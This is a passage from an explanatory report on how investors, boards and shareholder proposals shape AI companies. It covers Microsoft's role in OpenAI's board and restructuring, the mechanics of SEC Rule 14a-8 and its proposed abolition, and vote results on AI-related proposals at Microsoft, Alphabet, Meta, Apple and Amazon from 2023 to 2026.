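Text messages from 21 November show that Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella opposed two candidates for the OpenAI board, Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. GeekWire published the candidates' names in May 2026, when they became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

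Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers was "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway, alongside Bret Taylor and D'Angelo. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion. Musk's lawyers replied that Microsoft, which had no formal role, had vetted the directors of a charity.

Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up. Whatever Microsoft's motives, the settlement removed Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, the directors who had given the most weight to AI's risks, and at first replaced them with people known for business and government.

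Nadella also wanted to avoid another shock. "Surprises are bad," he told Bloomberg, in an interview that The Ticker quotes. After Altman's return, Microsoft obtained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying that the new board had made "significant progress". Regulators were examining large technology companies' influence over AI at the time. *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* (Bass, 2024) reported that Apple dropped its own plan for a place on the board at the same time. *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (Axios, 2024) reported that OpenAI decided to have no observers and to find a new way to keep its partners and investors such as Thrive and Khosla Ventures informed.

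Microsoft could leave OpenAI's boardroom and still have influence through its contracts and the computing power it supplied. By contrast, when Holden Karnofsky left the board in 2021, Open Philanthropy had already paid out its grant and owned no part of OpenAI.

### Funding that depended on a restructuring

Investors next used the terms of new funding to press for a different corporate structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, led a round of up to $40 billion that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These conditions gave investors influence over the company's structure that did not depend on board seats or votes.

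The investors wanted to change a limit on their returns. Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft's target return on its $13 billion investment was $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion to meet every target. About $6 billion of that would have gone to the non-profit, which was also entitled to any profits left after the targets were met.

OpenAI originally planned to end the non-profit's control as well. It abandoned that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The October 2025 restructuring removed the limits on returns but left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge.

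Microsoft's position changed as follows, according to Piedmont Exedra, Luciano-Adams and GeekWire's report of Nadella's testimony.

| | Before the restructuring | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to choose directors | None | None |
| Financial return | Limited to a target | 27% of the shares, with no limit |
| Rights to technology developed after AGI | None in the early agreements | Included |
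| Licence to sell OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, though OpenAI could sell it too | Non-exclusive since 2026 |

Luciano-Adams dates Microsoft's rights to technology developed after AGI to the 2023 agreement, while Piedmont Exedra dates them to 2025. The change matters for safety either way. Before Microsoft had a claim on AGI, OpenAI's non-profit could in principle have withheld its most powerful technology from its main commercial partner, much as DeepMind's founders had hoped to do with Google.

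In the restructuring, the Foundation received its 26% stake and rights to further shares. Together these were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In exchange, the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the investors' targets, which would have been worth most if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

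### What rights investors have now

Investors cannot elect OpenAI's directors. The OpenAI Foundation elects them through a special class of stock, Class N, and would keep that power even if it sold its whole 26% stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). Bracy, who campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, wants the SEC to examine the arrangement.

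The Foundation's independence is a separate problem. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company they oversee, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's company. The agreement with California required the Foundation to add one director without a seat on that board within a year. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of eleven. The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

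Musk's lawsuit might have clarified how far an investor may go in influencing a charity's board. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Microsoft of helping it betray its purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that in May 2026 the jury found he had sued too late, so it never considered whether Microsoft did anything wrong. The judge dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

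ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. If it lists with its present structure, public shareholders will have no say in choosing its directors.

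## How a shareholder proposal reaches a vote in the United States

Investors pressed OpenAI through funding terms and computing contracts they had negotiated. People who buy shares on the stock market have no such contracts, so their main tool is the shareholder proposal. Under Rule 14a-8, the company pays to send a qualifying proposal to every shareholder who can vote.

The SEC adopted the rule in 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule*, the SEC reasoned that a company's request for votes would mislead shareholders if it left out a proposal that managers knew about. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule, which was still in force at the start of December.

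### Drafting and filing

SOC Investment Group (2026), which works with union pension funds, has written a proposal for Amazon's 2027 meeting that asks the board to report the company's return on its investments in AI data centres, its own AI models and AI laboratories. The supporting statement cites capital spending of around $220 billion in 2026 and free cash flow of minus $42 billion over the latest twelve months. SOC's complaint is that Amazon may be wasting money on AI, and the proposal does not mention safety.

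The wording follows a common pattern. The proposal requests a report rather than ordering a change in the business, because state law may not allow shareholders to give a board orders. It lets Amazon omit proprietary information and asks only for a report "prepared at reasonable cost", which addresses objections the company's lawyers would otherwise raise about confidentiality and expense. The request and supporting statement together may not exceed 500 words.

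The SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, sets three ownership thresholds for filing a proposal. A filer must have held voting shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year, and must keep them until the meeting. Before the SEC tightened the rule in 2020, $2,000 held for one year was enough. Shareholders cannot add their holdings together to qualify, and each may file only one proposal per meeting.

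Only shares that carry a vote on the proposal count toward the ownership requirement, so Alphabet's Class C stock does not qualify. Someone who bought Anthropic shares when the company listed in November 2026 would need about 300 at the offer price and could not file a proposal until November 2027.

The table shows the rule's deadlines for a hypothetical company that published its last proxy statement on 10 April, plans to publish the next one on the same date, and receives a proposal on the last possible day.

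| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 11 December | Last day for the proposal to arrive, 120 days before the anniversary of the last proxy statement |
| 21 December to 10 January | The filer must offer times to meet the company |
| 25 December | Last day for the company to point out a procedural fault, such as missing proof of ownership; the filer then has 14 days to fix it |
| 20 January | Last day for the company to give the SEC and the filer its reasons for leaving the proposal out |
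| 11 March | Last day for the company to send the filer its opposing statement |
| 10 April | The company publishes the proxy statement |
| Late May | Shareholders vote |

### Grounds for leaving a proposal out

The rule lists thirteen grounds on which a company may exclude a proposal, and the company has to show that one of them applies. The most contested ground covers "ordinary business" matters. The SEC has explained that some tasks are so basic to running a company day to day that shareholders could not practically supervise them. It has traditionally made an exception for proposals that focus on a significant policy issue, unless they try to micromanage the company. A company could easily challenge a request to delay a particular model as ordinary business. A request for a report on how the board oversees dangerous capabilities asks for much less but would be harder to exclude.

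A company can also exclude a proposal about operations that make up less than 5% of its assets, earnings and sales, unless they are significant to its business in some other way. Amazon could hardly use this exclusion for AI as a whole. But a small research team can work on a dangerous system long before the system earns any revenue, so the team's work might fall below all three limits.

A third ground for exclusion applies when the company has already "substantially implemented" the request. A developer that has published a safety framework could use this ground to exclude a proposal asking for one, even if the sponsor thinks the framework is poor. The sponsor would have to ask for something the framework lacks, such as outside testing.

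Sponsors cannot use a proposal to question a director's competence. Shareholders who think a board knows too little about AI have to campaign against its members in board elections.

### Negotiation and the campaign

Many proposals never reach a vote because the company and the filer settle. The company may offer part of what the filer wants, such as a new section in its next annual report, if the filer withdraws the proposal. The company avoids a public vote, and the filer gets a definite promise instead of an advisory vote. Withdrawals leave much less of a public record than votes, so counts of winning proposals miss some of the filers' successes, as well as cases where a filer withdrew a proposal for very little in return.

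If it goes ahead, the company may print its reasons for opposing the proposal next to the filer's argument. The rule sets no word limit for the company. The filer or a representative must then present the proposal at the meeting. If neither turns up, without a good excuse, the company may exclude all the filer's proposals for the next two calendar years.

Filers also campaign, mostly by writing to large fund managers and publishing longer replies to the board. Large shareholders must file some of these written appeals on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Smaller shareholders used to file theirs voluntarily to reach professional investors for free. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) reports that SEC staff began opposing voluntary filings in January 2026, citing abuses. The SEC now proposes to end these filings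 for all shareholders.

### Why a losing vote can matter

Companies rarely carry out a proposal that loses, but a losing vote can still affect them indirectly. The human rights request at Microsoft in 2025 won 26% of the vote, which represented several hundred billion dollars of stock, and the people who voted those shares also vote on directors. Most large investors say little in public about the companies they own, so the result gives the board information it could not easily get otherwise. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) suggests this information is especially useful on newer subjects such as AI, where investors are still working out what to expect of companies.

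Repeated campaigns have changed corporate practice before, as with "proxy access", which lets long-standing shareholders put their own board candidates in the company's proxy statement. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, cites an SEC staff study as showing that proxy access spread from 6 companies to about 800. Many of the proposals behind that change won majorities, so it is better evidence for persistence than for the power of a minority vote.

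A company may exclude a proposal if it printed one on much the same subject in the past five years, the latest vote was within the past three years, and support in that vote fell below a set level. The level rises with the number of earlier votes. The last column of the table shows how much support a sponsor would need from the other shareholders if a founder cast 60% of the votes against the proposal.

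| Earlier votes in five years | Support needed at the latest vote | Support needed from everyone except the founder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5% | 12.5% |
| Two | 15% | 37.5% |
| Three or more | 25% | 62.5% |

The Microsoft request narrowly cleared even the highest level of support required to file again. At a founder-controlled company, a sponsor could persuade more than half of the other shareholders and still lose the right to file again.

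### How the SEC stopped refereeing

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal asked SEC staff whether they would object. The filer could reply, and the staff then sent a short letter saying whether they accepted the company's argument. The letters were not binding, but most companies included the proposal in their proxy statements if the staff disagreed with them.

In February 2025, SEC staff withdrew a 2021 bulletin that had made it harder for companies to exclude proposals. A proposal could previously survive the ordinary business test if it raised an issue important to society, but the issue must now be significant to the particular company. A sponsor worried about AI's effect on returns can easily meet that test at Amazon, but one worried about catastrophic risk has more trouble because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

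On 17 November 2025, SEC staff stopped giving their view on most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Keel, May and colleagues report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that the staff cited the backlog after a long government shutdown. Companies could still get a letter saying the SEC would not object. They only had to declare that they had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and the staff did not check whether they did.

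The SEC staff continued to review only claims that a proposal was improper under state law. A month earlier, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had questioned whether advisory proposals are a proper subject for shareholders under Delaware law, so companies could have used this review to test the idea. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Withdraws Indefinitely from the Shareholder Proposal Process* reports that no company requested such a review in the 2025–26 season.

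The Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) urged the SEC to reverse the change by the end of the season. Ballotpedia reported that two groups that organise proposals, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and As You Sow, sued the SEC in March 2026. The staff instead announced on 14 August that they would stop responding to exclusion requests altogether. This applies until they announce otherwise, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). Companies must still file their reasons 80 days before the proxy statement, but nobody at the SEC will rule on them.

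### Amazon and the first season without a referee

In 2025 Amazon asked SEC staff to agree that it could exclude twelve shareholder proposals, and they agreed to five. In 2026 it sought to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote. Its success rate rose from 42% to 100%, but the number of proposals it kept off the ballot rose only from five to at least seven. Amazon may have chosen stronger cases in 2026, and nobody can know how the staff would have ruled on them. But the seven sponsors could no longer rely on the staff's cheaper review and would have had to challenge Amazon's decision in court.

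Other companies seem to have been more cautious. By mid-June 2026, companies had included 66% of known proposals, up from 59% a year earlier, according to a Reuters count reported by IR Impact. In the *Petition Regarding Amendments to Rule 14a-8* (2026), a group of pension trustees and other investors wrote that fear of a lawsuit led many companies to print proposals they might have been able to exclude. The group expects companies to become bolder once they get used to excluding proposals without SEC staff review.

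The petition also reports that companies cited ordinary business in 28% of exclusions, and that in about 64% of those cases earlier staff decisions did not clearly settle the question. According to the petition, proposals on new subjects such as AI were at a disadvantage because neither side had much earlier guidance to rely on, and companies judged that small shareholders were less likely to sue.

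Six sponsors sued that season. Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026) reports that companies settled three of the cases by printing the proposal or disclosing what the sponsor wanted. Courts refused to intervene in two others, and in the sixth a court ordered BJ's Wholesale Club to include the proposal. Suing can therefore work, but a lawsuit costs far more than a $2,000 shareholding.

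### The plan to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed to leave the regulation of shareholder proposals entirely to state law and companies' governing documents. An executive order of December 2025, mainly about proxy advisers, had directed the SEC to review Rule 14a-8.

The SEC mainly argues that it never had the power to make the rule. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets it regulate how companies ask shareholders for their votes, but the SEC says that deciding which proposals belong on the ballot is a matter of corporate law, which Congress left to the states. Opponents reply that the SEC has repeatedly affirmed its authority over proposals, most recently in 2022. Long practice does not prove that the authority exists, so a court may have to decide.

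In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, Atkins (2026) denied that the SEC was trying to silence shareholders and said that competition between states would produce sensible rules. But the SEC's summary of the plan, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), acknowledges that existing state law does not require companies to print shareholder proposals. Unless the states act first, most companies could leave them out. McRitchie, an investor who campaigns against the plan, adds that boards can often change company bylaws without asking shareholders. States that compete to attract companies also have a reason to favour managers, and *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports warnings of a "race to bottom".

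The two sides also disagree about cost. McRitchie reports that the SEC expects abolition to save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, and that the agency puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He compares the savings with the gain in value that Cuñat and colleagues found when governance proposals narrowly passed. At one very large company, that gain would exceed centuries of the savings. However, AI proposals usually lose, so the study provides little evidence about their value.

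A second change would make it harder for a sponsor to pass an omitted proposal by appealing to shareholders directly. Shareholders who return a proxy card authorise management to vote for them. At present, a sponsor who appeals to enough shareholders can stop management from using those votes against an omitted proposal. Under the SEC's plan, management could use a shareholder's votes this way unless that shareholder ticked a box to refuse. A single box could cover every omitted proposal, and many shareholders would probably leave it blank.

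The SEC stopped taking comments on 20 November and could hold a final vote before the 2027 season. Haynes Boone expects a legal challenge, which could delay the rule's abolition. SOC Investment Group and other sponsors are therefore filing under a rule that the SEC may abolish before their proposals reach the ballot. McRitchie wants Congress to press the SEC to keep the current rule for proposals already filed.

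### Texas and Microsoft

Texas is one example of what state law might look like. Under section 21.373 of its Business Organizations Code, a listed company can choose to accept proposals only from shareholders who have held at least $1 million of its stock, or 3% of its voting shares, for six months. The filer must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The 60 investors behind Microsoft's human rights request in 2025 held about $80 million of stock and could have met the ownership requirement, but they would also have had to run a campaign on the scale of a contested board election to ask for a report.

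Companies can also choose to keep the present system. Microsoft has promised to do so until the end of 2027, Holloway reported a week after the SEC published its plan. Microsoft holds its annual meetings in December, so the promise should protect sponsors for one more round after the vote on 8 December 2026. After that, if the SEC has abolished the rule, sponsors may depend on Microsoft's goodwill or on the law of Washington State, where it is incorporated.

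## Shareholder proposals on AI, 2023 to 2026

Shareholders have voted on proposals about the risks of generative AI at the largest US technology companies every year since December 2023. They have rejected all of them, though one at Apple won 37.5% of the votes and two at Microsoft won more than a quarter. Most sponsors asked the company to publish a report on misinformation, training data, human rights or energy use, rather than hold back a model.

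### Microsoft

Arjuna Capital, a US sustainable investment firm, led the proposal on AI misinformation at Microsoft's meeting in December 2023. Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist and a long-time shareholder, presented it. He accused Microsoft of releasing a new technology "without the appropriate guardrails", Goldman reported. The proposal won 21% of the vote.

Microsoft shareholders rejected six proposals in December 2024, according to the company's *Submission of Matters to a Vote of Security Holders* (2024). Five asked for reports on AI misinformation, the sources of AI training data, AI tools for oil and gas producers, data centres in countries with poor human rights records, and the risks of weapons development, and the sixth was about investing in bitcoin. Three of these subjects returned in December 2025, and Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports the results.

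| Subject of the 2025 request | Votes in favour |
| --- | --- |
| Data centres in countries with poor human rights records | 27.48% |
| Whether Microsoft's human rights checks work | 26.34% |
| Use of data to train AI | 13.36% |
| AI tools for oil and gas producers | 8.75% |
| Censorship and Microsoft's European security programme | 0.79% |
| Censorship by generative AI | 0.69% |

The two most popular requests were about governments misusing Microsoft's technology. An individual shareholder filed the one on data centres, which singled out Saudi Arabia, according to GeekWire.

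The other proposal was about human rights due diligence, the checks a company makes to find and prevent harm connected to its products. In May 2025 Microsoft reported that an internal assessment and an outside review had found no evidence that the Israeli military was misusing its technology. The *Guardian* then reported that a military unit was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. In September Microsoft confirmed the newspaper's finding and cut off some services to the unit. The sponsors argued that the checks could not be working if a newspaper had to find the problem.

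Microsoft told shareholders before the vote that it was already adopting most of the improvements suggested by its outside lawyers, Covington & Burling. It also wrote to its employees about the subject a month before the meeting and filed the message with the SEC as *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (Microsoft, 2025). After the vote, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2025), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, welcomed the proposal's defeat. It said that the request was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel and that more than 70% of voting shares were cast against the proposal.

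In June 2026 Microsoft published a five-page summary of the Covington investigation. The sponsors filed the proposal again anyway. In *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft's Summary-of-Findings Report* (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, 2026), they called the summary a rare example of transparency but complained that it covered a single contract, did not explain the investigators' methods and mostly confirmed what Microsoft had disclosed before the 2025 vote.

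IPJC (2026), a Catholic peace and justice centre, has published the new resolution, which requests a report on how well Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses misuse of its AI and cloud services. It adds concerns about US immigration enforcement to those about Israel. Microsoft has acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, so a candid report would have to describe this limit. Better checks alone may not remove it, since Microsoft might need new contract terms to inspect customers' systems. Shareholders were due to vote on 8 December 2026.

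### Alphabet

Support for the proposals looks much lower at Alphabet than at Microsoft, partly because Alphabet's founders hold more than half of the votes. Alphabet's percentages also include abstentions in the total, which makes them very slightly lower than they would be under Microsoft's method. The table draws on Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025) and, for 2026, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the ballot. A dash means the subject did not come to a vote that year.

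| Subject of the request | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | 18.5% | 14.3% | – |
| Misinformation from generative AI | 17.6% | – | 9.3% |
| Use of data to train AI | – | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Climate goals and the growth of data centres | – | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Board oversight of AI | 7.4% | – | 3.7% |
| Privacy and government use of customer data | – | – | 6.0% |
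| Water use and AI | – | – | 1.5% |
| AI bias against religious or political views | – | 0.5% | – |

Arjuna filed the 2024 misinformation proposal. Alphabet's board recommended a vote against it and said the company's risk frameworks, product policies and tools already dealt with the problem. In a 2026 proposal, Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked the board to commission a third party to assess what more the company could do to limit false information. In its supporting statement, Vancity cited lawsuits over false claims by Google's AI and a test in which the Gemini model repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time.

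Alphabet (2026) replied in its proxy statement that a specialist team had run more than 350 exercises in 2025 to provoke harmful output from its models, and that Gemini 3 had gone through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model to date. The board concluded that an outside assessment would add nothing.

The Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE), a Canadian organisation, filed the 2026 request on board oversight on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. It wanted Alphabet's Audit Committee charter to make the committee responsible for overseeing AI, including risks to human rights. SHARE complained that when Alphabet rewrote its committee charters in October 2025, it removed the oversight of civil and human rights that it had added in 2020. SHARE named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that had already given a board committee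 responsibility for AI.

Alphabet's board answered that all the directors oversee AI together, and that its new Risk and Compliance Committee helps with AI risks "as needed". It argued that broad charters let committees respond to new problems. This is reasonable, but "as needed" leaves open SHARE's question of who must look at AI risks when nobody has raised one.

Zevin Asset Management, a responsible-investment firm, submitted the 2026 privacy proposal on behalf of two individual shareholders. They wanted a report on how weaknesses in Google's data controls could help governments carry out surveillance, censorship or targeting. One of their examples was Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to Israel. Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) reported that Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported the proposal, while the ADL and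 JLens, an investment adviser linked to it, urged shareholders to vote against it because they thought it singled out Israel.

Sponsors can also raise a proposal at the meeting without getting it into the proxy statement. One did this at Alphabet in 2025 with a request about preloading AI apps on Android phones, which received 342 votes in favor and 12.5 billion against.

### Meta

In 2024, Arjuna and Open MIC, a non-profit that campaigns on media and technology, asked Meta for an annual report on misinformation from generative AI. Meta's board said the report was unnecessary, citing its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and its spending on safety. Arjuna put support for the proposal at 17%, according to ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*. Julia Cedarholm of Arjuna said the firm wanted figures on how well the company prevents misinformation, because companies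 had so far offered only "platitudes".

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative US watchdog group, brought a proposal on training data to Meta in 2025, when it won 9.9% of the vote, and again in 2026, when it won 10.2%. For 2026, another shareholder asked Meta's board to oversee an assessment of how the company uses people's conversations with its chatbots to personalise advertising, according to *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment* from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network that keeps a database of shareholder proposals.

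Climate campaigners filed a similar request at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon in 2026, asking each company to explain how it would meet its greenhouse gas promises while AI and data centres use far more energy (Raimonde, 2026, *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*). All three boards replied that they already published enough about climate. The request won 6.9% of the vote at Meta. The proposal asked only for a report, but Kelly Poole of As You Sow, the non-profit behind the campaign, said the group ultimately wanted companies to ensure that nobody builds new fossil-fuel plants to power their data centres.

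### Apple, Amazon, Berkshire Hathaway and Palantir

Apple's vote in February 2024 was much closer than any of these. Index funds belonging to the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, asked for a report on how Apple uses AI in its business, particularly how that use affects workers. Apple opposed the request, but SEC staff refused to let the company leave it off the ballot, and the proposal won 37.5% of the vote. Apple has no controlling founder, so the proposal had a better chance there than it would have had at Alphabet or Meta.

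Amazon also gives each share one vote. The climate and data centre request won 20.1% there in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026, the best result in 2026 for an AI proposal at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. Another sponsor asked Amazon to set up a council to advise it on AI from the workers' point of view. That request won 0.001%, which suggests that it was missing from the proxy statement, like the one on Android apps at Alphabet. These figures come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, which is a firm that recommends to investors how to vote.

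Shareholders have filed few of these proposals at companies outside the technology industry. In 2024 they filed them at Netflix, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery after actors and writers went on strike partly over AI. In 2025 the only one Glass Lewis found outside the industry was at Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, where a shareholder asked for a board committee to oversee AI.

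The Congregation of the Sisters of St Joseph of Peace filed a shareholder proposal asking Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and immigration agencies, for an assessment of its effects on human rights. The sisters say that 56% of investors other than insiders supported them, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice quotes that figure in its campaign at Microsoft. The proposal failed because insiders hold so many of the votes.

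### What a report on training data would have required

The NLPC, for example, asked Alphabet to assess the risks of "the real or potential unethical or improper usage of external data" in its AI. Alphabet would have had to publish a report within a year of the meeting and update it annually. The report would have covered the risks to the company and the public, the steps Alphabet takes to reduce them, and how it measures whether those steps work.

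Alphabet could have written much of this quickly. It told shareholders that it already keeps an auditable record of the sources and uses of the data behind its AI models and applications. It also lets website owners refuse to have their pages used in AI training. Measuring whether the safeguards work would have been harder, because Alphabet would have needed a test it could fail, such as counting how often its training data still included pages whose owners had refused.

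The request would not have changed which data Alphabet uses. Alphabet would have decided what counts as unethical or improper, and it could have left out proprietary and legally privileged information, which might include the names of the datasets and anything relevant to the copyright lawsuits it faces. It could have satisfied the resolution with an uninformative document, which shareholders could have rejected only by filing again.

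The Deccan Herald opinion article *Alphabet's AI critics are asking the wrong questions* argued that all three AI requests at Alphabet in 2025 lacked substance because Alphabet would commission the studies itself, instead of leaving them to independent regulators or researchers. Vancity's 2026 request for a third-party assessment addressed part of this objection, though Alphabet would still have hired the third party. Vancity's request won about half as much support as Arjuna's request for a company report had won in 2024.

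### Who files, and why left and right ask for the same report

| Type of filer | Examples | What they asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious investors | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, United Church of Canada's pension plan | Human rights checks at Microsoft, board oversight of AI at Alphabet |
| Unions and their allies | AFL-CIO, SOC Investment Group | AI and workers at Apple, the return on AI spending at Amazon |
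| Responsible-investment firms | Arjuna, Trillium, Zevin, Vancity | Misinformation, climate goals, privacy |
| Conservative groups | NLPC, Inspire Investing | Training data, AI bias, water use |

Most of these filers are tiny compared with the companies they target. Arjuna managed $319 million when it filed at Alphabet and Meta in 2024, according to Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'*. Several have filed proposals on the same subject at more than one company.

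Six of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet in 2026 came from religious, union-linked or responsible investors, and four came from conservative groups. The two camps sometimes request nearly the same report. The NLPC's request on training data closely follows the wording of Arjuna's misinformation request at Meta but covers a different risk. Both sponsors asked for an annual report on risks to the company's "operations and finances, and to public welfare", the company's remedies, and how it would measure them.

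One reason is that left and right distrust technology companies over some of the same conduct. In its statement to Alphabet, the NLPC mentioned the company's ties to US intelligence agencies and the possible surveillance of Americans. Zevin also raised surveillance in its statement, but used the contract with Israel as its example. A report suits both sides because they can agree that a company should explain itself without agreeing on what it should do.

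Sponsors of every kind need votes from the same large fund managers. Because these managers have to justify their decisions by their clients' interests, sponsors write about lawsuits, fines and reputation. NLPC (2025) argued that Alphabet could use stronger privacy protection to set itself apart from Microsoft and Meta, an argument any investor could accept. By contrast, Inspire's request about bias against religious and political views won 0.5% of the vote.

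A filer's politics does not determine how much support a proposal gets. The NLPC, a conservative group, filed the best-supported AI proposal at Alphabet in 2026, a request on training data. But conservative groups also filed the three least-supported proposals on the ballot. In one of them, on water, Inspire asked Alphabet to report on cost and efficiency and to avoid "non-fiduciary metrics". It won 1.5% of the vote. Trillium's climate proposal, which was also about the resources that data centres consume, won almost five times as much.

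### Why support has fallen

Glass Lewis calculates that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4% of the vote in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The number of proposals rose over the same period, reaching at least ten for the first time in 2026. Support may have fallen because the proposals covered different subjects or made more prescriptive requests, because of politics, or because investors are more satisfied with what companies tell them.

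The first explains a good deal, because each year's average covers a different set of proposals. Nine of the 2026 results are public in Glass Lewis' article and the Alphabet figures above, and they average 7.7%. Without the Amazon worker council proposal, which received 0.001%, the average is 8.7%. Tracking the same requests from year to year gives a better comparison.

| Company and request | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
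| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, AI-driven advertising | 18.5% | 14.3% | – |
| Alphabet, online safety for children | 14.1% | 9.3% | – |
| Alphabet, training data | – | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Alphabet, climate goals | – | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Meta, training data | – | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Amazon, climate goals | – | 20.1% | 18.4% |

The four requests voted on in both years averaged 12.6% support in 2025 and 12.0% in 2026. Investors who had supported these requests mostly kept doing so, which means the fall in the overall average came mainly from new, unpopular proposals.

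Average support also depends on which companies are included. Alphabet's three AI proposals in 2024 averaged 14.5%, and Arjuna's proposal at Meta won about 17%. If Glass Lewis counted all four, other proposals must have done much better to bring the average up to 21.4%, most likely at Amazon, where no founder controls the vote. Seven of the nine known results for 2026 come from Alphabet and Meta.

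Support for proposals filed in both 2024 and 2025 fell between the two years. The advertising proposal at Alphabet lost almost a quarter of its support, and the request on children's safety, which is not mainly about AI, lost a third. Support for giving each Alphabet share one vote barely moved, from 31.3% to 30.6%. Shareholders had become less supportive of proposals on social questions in general, while those who objected to the founders' control objected as much as before.

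That pattern fits the political explanation. Raimonde reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from environmental and social proposals amid the backlash against ESG investing. But the two human rights requests at Microsoft still won more than a quarter of the votes in December 2025. Investors who have become wary of such proposals may still support one when the company has confirmed the misconduct.

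Glass Lewis puts more weight on how sponsors write their requests. It cites the 3.7% support for SHARE's proposal on the Audit Committee, and concludes that investors are reluctant to override a board unless the sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Audit committees also have a growing list of other risks to watch. These reasons probably explain why requests to reorganise the board do badly, but they explain less of the decline in support. Even a modest request of this kind struggled in 2024, when the proposal on AI principles and board oversight won 7.4%, less than half the support for that year's request on misinformation. EdenTree Investment Management, which voted for the proposal, told PRI that it would have formalised the oversight the Audit Committee was already providing.

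Investors may also think that companies now disclose enough. Alphabet publishes an annual report on responsible AI and detailed notes on its main models, and its board cites them in opposing almost every AI proposal. But support for the training data requests held steady, and it should have dropped too if satisfaction were the main cause. Microsoft's December 2026 vote will give some evidence, because Microsoft has published its summary since shareholders last voted. A sharp fall in support might mean that investors found the summary sufficient, though it could also reflect the wider retreat.

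### Which proposals can return

Under SEC rules, a proposal needs at least 5% support after one vote, or 15% after two, to be filed again, which could keep several of these subjects off the ballot. Alphabet's shareholders have voted twice on each of the training data and climate requests, so the 15% level applies, and neither reached it, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that both can come back in 2027.

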